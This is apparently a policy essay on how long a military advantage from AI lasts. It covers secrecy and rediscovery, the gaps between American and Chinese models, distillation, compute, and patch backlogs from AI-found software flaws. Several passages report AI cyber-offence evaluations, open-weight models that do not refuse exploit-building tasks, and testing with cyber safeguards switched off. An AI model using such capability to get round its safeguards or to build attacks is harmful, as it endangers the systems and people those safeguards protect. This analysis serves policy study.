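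Their remaining case involves a capability that was not secret. In September 2010 China, which then supplied 97 per cent of the world's rare earth exports, cut them off during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days. Importing countries then invested in other sources, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had wasted a threat it could have saved for something more important.

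Later events weakened that conclusion. China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, and some carmakers abroad had to halt production for lack of magnets. The weakness had been well known for 15 years, but building mines and refineries had proved slow and expensive. In the model, stealth depends both on whether the rival notices the method and on whether it can field a countermeasure. A leader may therefore be able to use a well-known method repeatedly if the remedy takes years to build.

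### Concealing a capability or showing it

The timing model assumes that a secret has no value until its owner uses it, but a government may also want to reveal a capability to deter an enemy. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines "clandestine capabilities", such as many cyber weapons, which may stop working once an opponent learns about them. For example, if the United States could disable North Korean missiles through a software flaw, North Korea could repair the flaw once it knew.

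During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines. American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviet Union would respond by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it lost. The ability could not deter the Soviet Union while it was secret. Announcing that the submarines were easy to find would not have helped much either, because an enemy has little reason to believe such a claim without proof, and the enemy may learn from the proof what to fix.

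Green and Long recommend that a state deciding whether to reveal a capability consider how unusual it is and how easily the opponent could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The capability was unique, and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it depended on fairly easily, so the United States had strong reason to conceal it. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that the Soviet Union was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. Other sources could provide similar intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were too resistant to change to overhaul their communications quickly.

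AI could force governments to hide some capabilities that they could otherwise safely reveal. A government loses little by demonstrating a capability if an opponent needs years to work out a countermeasure, but it may lose the capability if the opponent's engineers can use AI to design one in a month. Faster design matters most where the countermeasure is also easy to field. AI would have been of little use, for example, to Soviet air defence commanders who did not want to change their procedures.

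A government can also show what a capability does while misleading its opponent about how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union know that stealth aircraft were real and, according to an architect of the deception campaign, planted false technical information about them. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Such deception would be harder against a rival that used AI to check each planted document against physics and the rest of its intelligence, though AI would also help the deceiver write more consistent documents.

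A leader that can quickly replace its methods has less reason to hide them. In *Selective Disclosure*, published by War on the Rocks, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken argues that a state with several follow-on capabilities ready may want to disclose one to make its competitor spend money on a response, while a state with few options should guard what it has. He adds that governments have historically kept electronic warfare and code-breaking among their most closely guarded secrets because opponents can counter them quickly.

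Secrecy also makes a capability harder to use well. Green and Long describe American war games, even classified ones, in which players had to trust that secret capabilities existed and would work. One war-gamer called them "magic pixie dust". Commanders who have never planned around a method may gain little from it when they first receive it. The timing model could represent this by lowering the gain from each use, which would make long concealment less attractive.

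### Secrets that a rival can work out

Some secrets are easier to rediscover than others. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes social secrets from technological ones. A social secret is a fact about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. It stays secret as long as security holds and nobody can predict what the people involved would do. A technological secret is a fact about the physical world or mathematics, which anyone clever enough could discover without stealing it.

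Public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, shows that others can rediscover a technological secret. Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered it in the early 1970s and kept it secret. Academics in the United States independently published the same ideas a few years later, which no amount of security at GCHQ could have prevented. AI could increase the number of minds able to make such a discovery, and Pruet and colleagues worry that it might suddenly expose information on which the balance of power depends.

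AI threatens social secrets differently, because it can look for patterns in what people and organisations do and may infer a decision that nobody leaked. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces through patterns in their operations. But people can change their minds, and armed forces can vary their routines once they know that someone is watching. The military methods most exposed to rediscovery are therefore those that rest on physics, which nobody can change to protect a secret, or on flaws in widely used software. A method that depends on surprise about time and place should last longer, though usually for only one operation.

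Pruet and colleagues also argue that AI could make it harder to see what an adversary is working on. Major military research has usually required many people and heavy investment, which foreign intelligence services can watch for. Research by AI could take place in a small data centre and be almost invisible from outside. AI might therefore help a rival find the leader's secret without anyone noticing.

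It is difficult for the leader to estimate how long a secret advantage will last, because a rival that finds the weakness in its own systems can repair it in what looks like a routine update. The leader may then go on paying to maintain a secret that no longer works and find out only when it tries to use it in a war. Testing the secret beforehand carries the same risk of exposure as using it. A rival may also keep the method for its own attacks, which is worse for the leader than a repair if both sides have the same weakness.

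Pruet and colleagues do not estimate how much sooner secrets will come out. They argue that studying existing models will give governments too little warning, because governments need to know years in advance whether they can still keep something secret for decades. They had an unusually direct example in the events of late 2026.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. These weaknesses come from the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. They do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

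The discoveries had been secret for months. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that progress had been much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately.

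The British government's National Cyber Security Centre supported the main claim. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calling the discovery new and valid. The centre added that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use.

This is a clear case of rediscovery with AI, on a problem far harder than most software bugs. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other in mathematics that human experts had studied for decades. Either company would have been wrong to assume that only it had found weaknesses, but one case is not enough to calculate a rate of rediscovery. The companies are withholding the dates and have not revealed whether they found exactly the same weaknesses. They also build similar models and employ people from the same small field. A laboratory with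 much weaker models might have found nothing.

In the timing model, a broken code is an unusual secret because it can have very high stealth. An agency that has recorded encrypted messages can decrypt them on its own computers without touching the target's network. Q is then almost as high as P, so w(P − Q)V is close to zero and the agency should start reading at once. It risks exposing the secret when it acts on what it reads. Axelrod cites a claim that Britain did not protect Coventry from a German air raid in 1940, to avoid revealing that it was reading German codes. Historians dispute the story, but Britain did have to weigh acting on what it read against the risk of revealing its source.

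New encryption would not end such an advantage completely, because it protects new messages but not those that someone has already copied. Pruet and colleagues quote a warning from the American standards agency NIST about adversaries who collect encrypted data now, hoping to decrypt it later.

A government that finds such a weakness could therefore gain a great deal by keeping it secret, but it would leave its own banks, companies and agencies open to anyone else who found it. The case for repair grows stronger as rediscovery becomes more likely. The American government moved towards repair. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

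Even a careful warning helps a rival a little. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the difficulty of alerting the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. The joint statement confirmed that weaknesses exist and ruled out some places to look for them, though it did not explain how to attack anything. A rival deciding whether to devote a large amount of computing power to the search now knows that the search can succeed. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. There was less reason to withhold details in that case, because neither attack affected systems in use.

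The case for a pause rests partly on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and make progress on breaking encryption. A pause would leave less to steal, but it would not stop Chinese researchers from finding the same weaknesses with their own models. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has the stronger argument if rivals are close to finding the weaknesses themselves. If they are several years behind, keeping the work small and well guarded could give defenders most of the time they need to replace the old encryption.

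## Whether rivals have comparable models

A rival's model is comparable if it is good enough to copy or counter the leader's new military use, even if it scores lower overall. Copying or countering a use is often easier than finding it. The leader has to search through many possible uses, most of which fail, while a rival that has seen one succeed knows that it can work and roughly where to look. But sometimes responding is harder. For example, telling decoys from real missile launchers may require a much better AI system than designing the decoys did.

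A rival's model can be comparable on one task and far behind on another. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It includes scores for Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public and that did best at turning patches into exploits.

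| Task | GLM-5.2 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits from patches (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

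The mathematics problems are too easy to reveal a difference between the two models, so the scores don't show that GLM-5.2 is equally good at mathematics. A rival using GLM-5.2 would still be no worse off if its response needed only mathematics of that level, but it would be at a serious disadvantage if it had to build exploits.

A rival with a weaker model can make up some of the difference by running it more times, as long as the model sometimes succeeds at the task and the rival can tell when it has. If each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of success, ten attempts give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success.

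### How rivals get their models

A rival can rent a model, download one, imitate one, steal one or train its own. Renting means paying for a public service, which gives cheap access to some of the best models. But the provider can close the account, and its safeguards block much of the work on attacks. The provider can also read the questions, so an air force that asked an American service why its radars were failing would reveal the problem to an American company.

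Open-weight models avoid these problems because the rival runs them on its own machines and nobody can withdraw them. The rival can also remove their safeguards, though it may not need to. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. An attacker may get more use from a somewhat weaker model that does such tasks than from a stronger one that refuses them.

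Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developers send the teacher many questions, record its answers and any visible reasoning, and train the student to respond in the same way. They don't need access to the teacher's parameters. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of sending its Claude models millions of requests from thousands of fraudulent accounts.

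Distillation saves a developer much of the work of teaching a model to use what it knows, but the developer still needs a capable model to start from. In a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600, the team started from Meta's Llama model and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model. Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, illustrates the savings by comparing the $600 with the $82,000 it cost to train Llama. The comparison is misleading because the $600 came on top of Llama's cost.

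It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Elbaum thinks a significant part of it highly likely does, because Chinese companies lack the computing power to discover the same abilities by trial and error, but concedes that measuring the share would be complex. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did poorly at building exploits. One possible reason is that distillation can only use answers the copied model gives, and safeguards on public services keep that model from giving many answers about building exploits.

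Theft would give a rival the leader's own model, even an unreleased one, but the rival would still need chips to run it. Training a model from scratch takes the most time and computing power, but the result does not depend on what American companies choose to sell. A developer can combine these routes, for example by training its own base model and then distilling skills into it.

### The gap in months and the gap in scores

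The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, or seven on average. Epoch AI also found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points.

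Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gain would take about seven months, not four.

The lag between rivals' models is hard to measure, mainly because companies release models in steps. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three methods. An analyst can count the months since the release of the leading model that scored just above the rival's, do the same for the one just below, or compare fitted trend lines. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. It had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), which was more than eight months old, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, a lead equal to almost seven months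 of progress at 14 points a year. The three methods therefore give lags of five, eight and almost seven months, and the margin of error on Kimi's score is wider than all these differences.

A gap in months measures only the time since the leader passed the rival's present level, so a rival can be a few months behind but far behind in ability if the leader has since made a large jump. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model reached the level of an earlier American one after 93 days. Yet the Moonshot model scored only 46 or 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. EconoTimes puts that 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models, but the gap is now 18 or 19 points because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65.

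The smallest published gap comes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart (reported in Caixin Global, 2026). The figure is based on Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena scores work like chess ratings, which have no natural zero, so a percentage gap is hard to interpret. If the top score was about 1,500, the gap was about 40 points, and voters preferred the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. This suggests the models are close to parity in conversation, but few voters test them on military tasks such as breaking into a network or analysing a radar recording.

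The choice of tests can matter as much as the method. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) compared two estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind American models. The gap was about two months on DeepSeek's own benchmarks and about eight months on CAISI's. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some non-public ones, which developers could not have trained on. Its results are the better guide to unfamiliar problems, such as those a new military use presents. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task, so it would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

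The gap tends to widen on long tasks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports test results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 tests of specific hacking skills, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older. On a simulated attack that combined many skills, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The first lag is shorter than the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models in 2025, and the second is near the low end of that range. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made.

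The evidence from Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is mixed. The two governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest leading models. According to The Decoder, it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76 per cent for the leading American models. It did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. But TechInformed reports that it completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A rival that needs just one success could therefore be three months behind, but one that needs exploits on demand would not yet have a usable model.

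### Why a free model still needs chips

An AI agent uses chips the whole time it is working, so a country with ten times the computing power can run about ten times as many copies of the same model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes this as having ten times more AI workers and argues that focusing on preventing model parity overlooks this advantage.

The United States has far more computing power than China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips are probably inside. The paper estimates that the data centre has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000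 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and the top of the range is an eighth.

One site is a poor measure of a whole country, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger, but their sales figures suggest a similar gap for China as a whole. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye estimate that each is equivalent to 0.76 H100s, so together they would have about 60 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

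China also has older Nvidia chips and rents computers abroad, which narrows the gap. Elbaum estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing and China has 15 per cent. How much of its computing each country gives its military is a political decision. American companies use most of their chips to train models and serve customers, and China could give its military priority at a data centre in a crisis.

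More computing power helps most with hard problems. Suppose the leader has enough for 1,000 attempts at a problem and the rival has enough for 100. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, both are almost certain to solve it. If the chance is one in a thousand, the leader has a 63 per cent chance of solving it and the rival less than 10 per cent. So if seeing a military use makes it much easier to copy or counter, a shortage of chips should hurt a country less when it is responding to a use it has seen than when it is searching for new ones. The rival could still fall behind if the leader fielded more uses than the rival's AI agents could work on at once.

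Access to chips also affects how soon rivals can release their next models. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more. If that happens, the next lag will be longer than the averages for the past three years. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States could lock in a lead by tightening these controls and disrupting distillation, though the company would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

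### Models that companies hold back

Public comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. The leader may be using one of them, and then the real gap is larger than the published one. A company may withhold a model because it considers it dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or because it is still testing it. The researchers who found the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 were testing unreleased models. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so nobody outside the companies and perhaps their governments knows the real gap.

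A single generation of models can make a large difference. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to compromise it in every attempt. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold for much longer.

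The models would probably do worse against a real organisation, because the test network had no defenders watching it, a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and OpenAI had switched off their cyber safeguards. But the older model also faced a network without defenders, and it never succeeded. A rival one generation behind would therefore have had no comparable model for this task, even if the average gap across many benchmarks looked small. If Chinese models continue to trail by about seven months, one would pass the same test around the middle of 2027.

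AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, so a government can already see some models early. According to Elbaum, a 2026 US executive order creates a voluntary framework for identifying "covered frontier models" and gives federal agencies access to them for up to 30 days before the public. The order's purpose is security, but a government that can test a model for dangerous abilities can also learn how those abilities might help its own forces.

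### Dotterrer's argument against stockpiling an AI lead

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a researcher at the Army Cyber Institute, argued in a March 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the United States cannot treat an AI advantage as a stockpile. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for almost a century, but only nine countries have built a nuclear weapon, because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. The ideas and materials for AI are easier to get. Researchers publish their methods, companies release open-weight models, and chips are sold around the world. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, programmers produced improved versions within weeks.

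Dotterrer calls this "idea fluidity" and concludes that the advantage goes to whoever can put a new model to use fastest. That requires engineers who understand both AI and military problems, and chips, including some that work on ships and aircraft without a connection to a data centre. The Pentagon now aims to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Dotterrer argues that a model's abilities are spreading to adversaries every week it spends in testing.

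The comparison with uranium probably understates how hard it is to obtain chips in large numbers. Dotterrer describes export controls as porous and notes that in December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. But the later figures for Horinger and Huawei show a much larger gap in computing power than in models. Ideas about how to build the most advanced models also spread less easily than they did, because leading American companies now publish little about how they train theirs. Dotterrer's estimate that open-weight models lag by three months is close to Epoch's, but the results for Kimi K3 show that the lag can be much longer on a particular military task.

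During a four-month lead in models, the leader could stockpile software flaws, weapon designs and plans for deception. These would stay useful after the rival got an equal model, because the rival would still have to find or counter each one. A short lead in models can therefore produce some much longer military advantages, though how long they last depends on how soon the stockpiled items are rediscovered and how well the rival can reconstruct them.

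The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* warns that the 30-day goal could make the armed forces more dependent on a few suppliers, and that wider sharing of data would give spies more to attack. Elbaum adds that current testing cannot keep up with updates, so a new version might lose an ability that troops rely on.

### Elbaum's proposal for exclusive access

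Elbaum agrees that a lead in models does not last, but wants the Pentagon to lengthen it. The Pentagon would place liaison officers inside the leading AI companies to learn about new models months before release. When the officers spotted a major advance, the government would negotiate a period in which only the American military could use the model. The National Security Council would provide the legal authority for the delay, and the Pentagon would pay the company an "overmatch premium" for lost sales. During that period, the military would also train the model on its own recent operational data, which a rival could not obtain by distilling the public version.

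A simple calculation shows what the delay could achieve. Suppose the military gets a model one month before its release, and rivals need four months after the release to produce an equal. The military then has the better model for five months. If it needs three months to integrate the model into its systems, it has two months of exclusive use:

1 + 4 − 3 = 2

Without early access, the period of exclusive use would be only one month, so a one-month delay doubles it. Cutting integration from three months to one, with the same early access, would extend it to four months. If rivals needed seven months (the average for Chinese models since 2023) instead of four, the original two months would become five.

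The calculation assumes that the rival can use an equal model in the field as soon as it has one. If the rival also needs three months for integration, the leader has five months of exclusive use instead of two. Slow adoption therefore shortens this period only if the rival is faster, and only by the difference between the two sides' integration times.

Critics object that an adversary can send a model hundreds of thousands of queries within days of its release and begin distilling it. Elbaum replies that companies release new models every four to six months, so the United States would already be launching the next one by the time the adversary had finished copying the last. Elbaum's reply is roughly right for releases but not for models in military service. If a new model came out every five months, then on the numbers above, American forces would have an exclusive model for two months out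 of every five. For the other three, the rival would have an equal of the model they were using while they were still integrating the next one. To stay ahead all the time, they would need four months of early access to every model, which means the Pentagon would receive each new model only a month after its predecessor went on sale.

A company would want a great deal of money to delay releasing a model. Elbaum acknowledges that a company could lose customers and staff if it waited even a few months, and that competitors in allied countries would not have to wait. Elbaum cites Project Glasswing, a release staggered for safety reasons, as evidence that companies will cooperate, but they may be less willing to do so repeatedly for military purposes.

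Delaying a release slows only rivals that learn from the released model. A company that trains its own models without distillation would finish on the same date, and someone might steal the model during the exclusive period. If distillation accounts for only a small part of China's progress, most of the benefit would have to come from the military getting models sooner than it does now, rather than from keeping them off the market.

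The delay would also prevent software companies from using the model to find flaws in their own products, so hospitals and power companies would wait longer for repairs. If a rival used its own model to find the same flaws during those months, exclusive military access would have made American systems easier to attack.

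## Why a rival with good models may still respond slowly

A rival with a good enough AI model may work out within days how to counter a new military use, then take months to put the countermeasure into service. The best figures on this kind of delay come from software, because Anthropic publishes how many flaws its models have found and how many of those people have since fixed.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

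Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had models as capable as Mythos Preview. About 50 partner organisations used the model on their own software, and Anthropic used it on more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, or 6 per cent. These figures come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted that week in a post on the security website Openwall (2026). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the same day, 1,129 of the reports had gone straight to maintainers, at their request, without being checked first. For the rest, Anthropic or an outside security firm had first reproduced the flaw, judged how serious it was and looked for an existing fix. In both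 cases, the maintainers then have to design, test and release a patch.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of the reports were recent. Some maintainers release fixes without announcing them, so Anthropic may have missed a few. Maintainers were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

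Later figures show that the shortage of time was only part of the explanation. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, or 12 per cent. Maintainers had by then had more than five months to deal with the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60 per cent would still have been open. The comparison is rough because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

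Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23 a week. The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Roughly 28,000 other possible flaws had neither been reviewed by outsiders nor been sent straight to a maintainer. Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits how fast it can report them.

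Some of the unpatched flaws may be minor ones that volunteers can reasonably leave for later, and some of the reports that nobody checked first may be false alarms. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity also found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixes while its dashboard showed 421, but on either count fewer than one in five reported flaws had a patch.

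Companies that repaired their own code were much faster, even though they had a weaker model. Customers of a security tool that Anthropic sells used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer in another organisation. It doesn't say how many companies took part or how many flaws they left open, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

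### What the backlog means for an armed force

An armed force could easily build up a similar backlog. If its AI finds a thousand weaknesses in the force's radars, engineers still have to check them, and commanders have to decide which ones justify taking a radar out of service. If the AI improved only at finding weaknesses, the backlog would grow.

However, nobody was attacking most of the Glasswing flaws, and nobody could order the maintainers to fix them. An air force that is losing aircraft every night can assign its best engineers to the problem and drop other work. A rival would therefore probably solve one urgent problem faster than the backlog suggests.

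The software figures are too optimistic in another way. Once a maintainer has written a patch, copying it takes almost no work, whereas a factory has to build every interceptor or radar. Anthropic also counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the fix, but users may then take weeks to install it.

### After the design is finished

Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, wrote *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment about what slows the American armed forces' adoption of AI. He uses autonomous drones as a case study and draws on interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers. Many of the delays he describes come after someone already has a working design.

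The most obvious obstacle to a fast response is production. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Steckler blames slow purchasing procedures as well as weak industry. American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and one manufacturer said that limits on Chinese components made building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive".

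Some parts have only two or three suppliers in the world. A company that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that it competes for engines with the builders of AI data centres, who buy the same engines for their generators. AI can help engineers redesign a product around a missing part, but they still have to test the new version and find someone to make it.

Installation can take as long as production. If an air force has to refit 200 aircraft, each refit takes two weeks, and it can spare only ten aircraft at a time, the work will take 40 weeks, however quickly AI designed the new equipment. Software is easier to install, though a force with many kinds of equipment has to adapt it to each kind. In Ukraine, engineers need hours to make new AI software work with the mix of handmade, 3D-printed and factory-built drones.

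People also have to learn to use the new equipment. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, and experienced Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and pilot error caused some crashes during that time. Drone pilots learn faster, but Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a new drone pilot still needs about three months to become minimally effective.

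AI can shorten training by taking over the hardest part of a job. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A rival that already has such software could rely on less skilled pilots.

Someone must also have the authority to make a change and be willing to use it. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The update was ready, but the crew had no doctrine or training that gave them a reason to trust it. Such delays can shrink quickly when leaders accept more risk. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it has since cut that to as little as two weeks.

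A rival also needs data on how the leader's systems behave, which good AI does not supply. The Switchblade, an American attack drone, did poorly in Ukraine because its initial testing had not prepared it for Russian jamming. American companies that tested their products at the front did better. In this respect, a rival under attack has an advantage over a force at peace, because every attack gives it new evidence if it records what happened. Many forces do not record such evidence. The US Navy, for example, keeps only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produce.

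### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

More spending can overcome some of these obstacles, but others require an armed force to reorganise itself. Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), based adoption-capacity theory on that distinction. The theory tries to explain why only some countries can adopt a military innovation. A country needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. The more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads.

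Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and organisational change, which fits the long struggles of the Soviet and Chinese navies. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require comparatively little reorganisation. Suicide terrorism costs little, but Horowitz classifies it as requiring a great deal of organisational change.

Expensive innovations tend to reinforce the existing balance of power because rich countries can afford them, while cheap ones threaten it. The first country to adopt an innovation keeps its advantage longer if the innovation requires a lot of reorganisation. Horowitz expects an armed force to reorganise more easily if it defines its job broadly and spends more on experiments. A recent defeat or change of regime also helps, because it breaks up old habits.

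AI should lower the financial barrier more than the organisational one. The theory treats technology with civilian uses as cheaper to adopt, and a country can now download a capable model for free. If money matters less, differences between countries will depend more on how easily they can reorganise. A poor country that lets junior officers change tactics might then respond faster than a rich one with the same model.

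However, the theory is hard to test. In a *Book Review* for the Yale Review of International Studies, one critic objects that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capacity, which makes it easy to infer that a country had it just because it succeeded. An old organisation might also have survived because it is good at adapting. The theory also largely leaves out how badly a country wants an innovation. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons despite being one of the world's poorest countries.

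A rival under attack has a strong motive to reorganise quickly. The Luftwaffe reorganised the control of its night fighters within weeks of the Hamburg raids, even though that changed the work of controllers and pilots across Germany. A countermeasure may also require less reorganisation than copying the new use would. Russian drone crews needed little more than a new instruction to fly above the range of Ukrainian machine guns.

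### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany copied it within three to five years, even though its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compare this with China's attempt to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Twenty years after China began, its stealth fighter was still inferior to the F-22, even though China had a faster-growing economy than imperial Germany, much better access to foreign technology, and a huge programme of cyber espionage.

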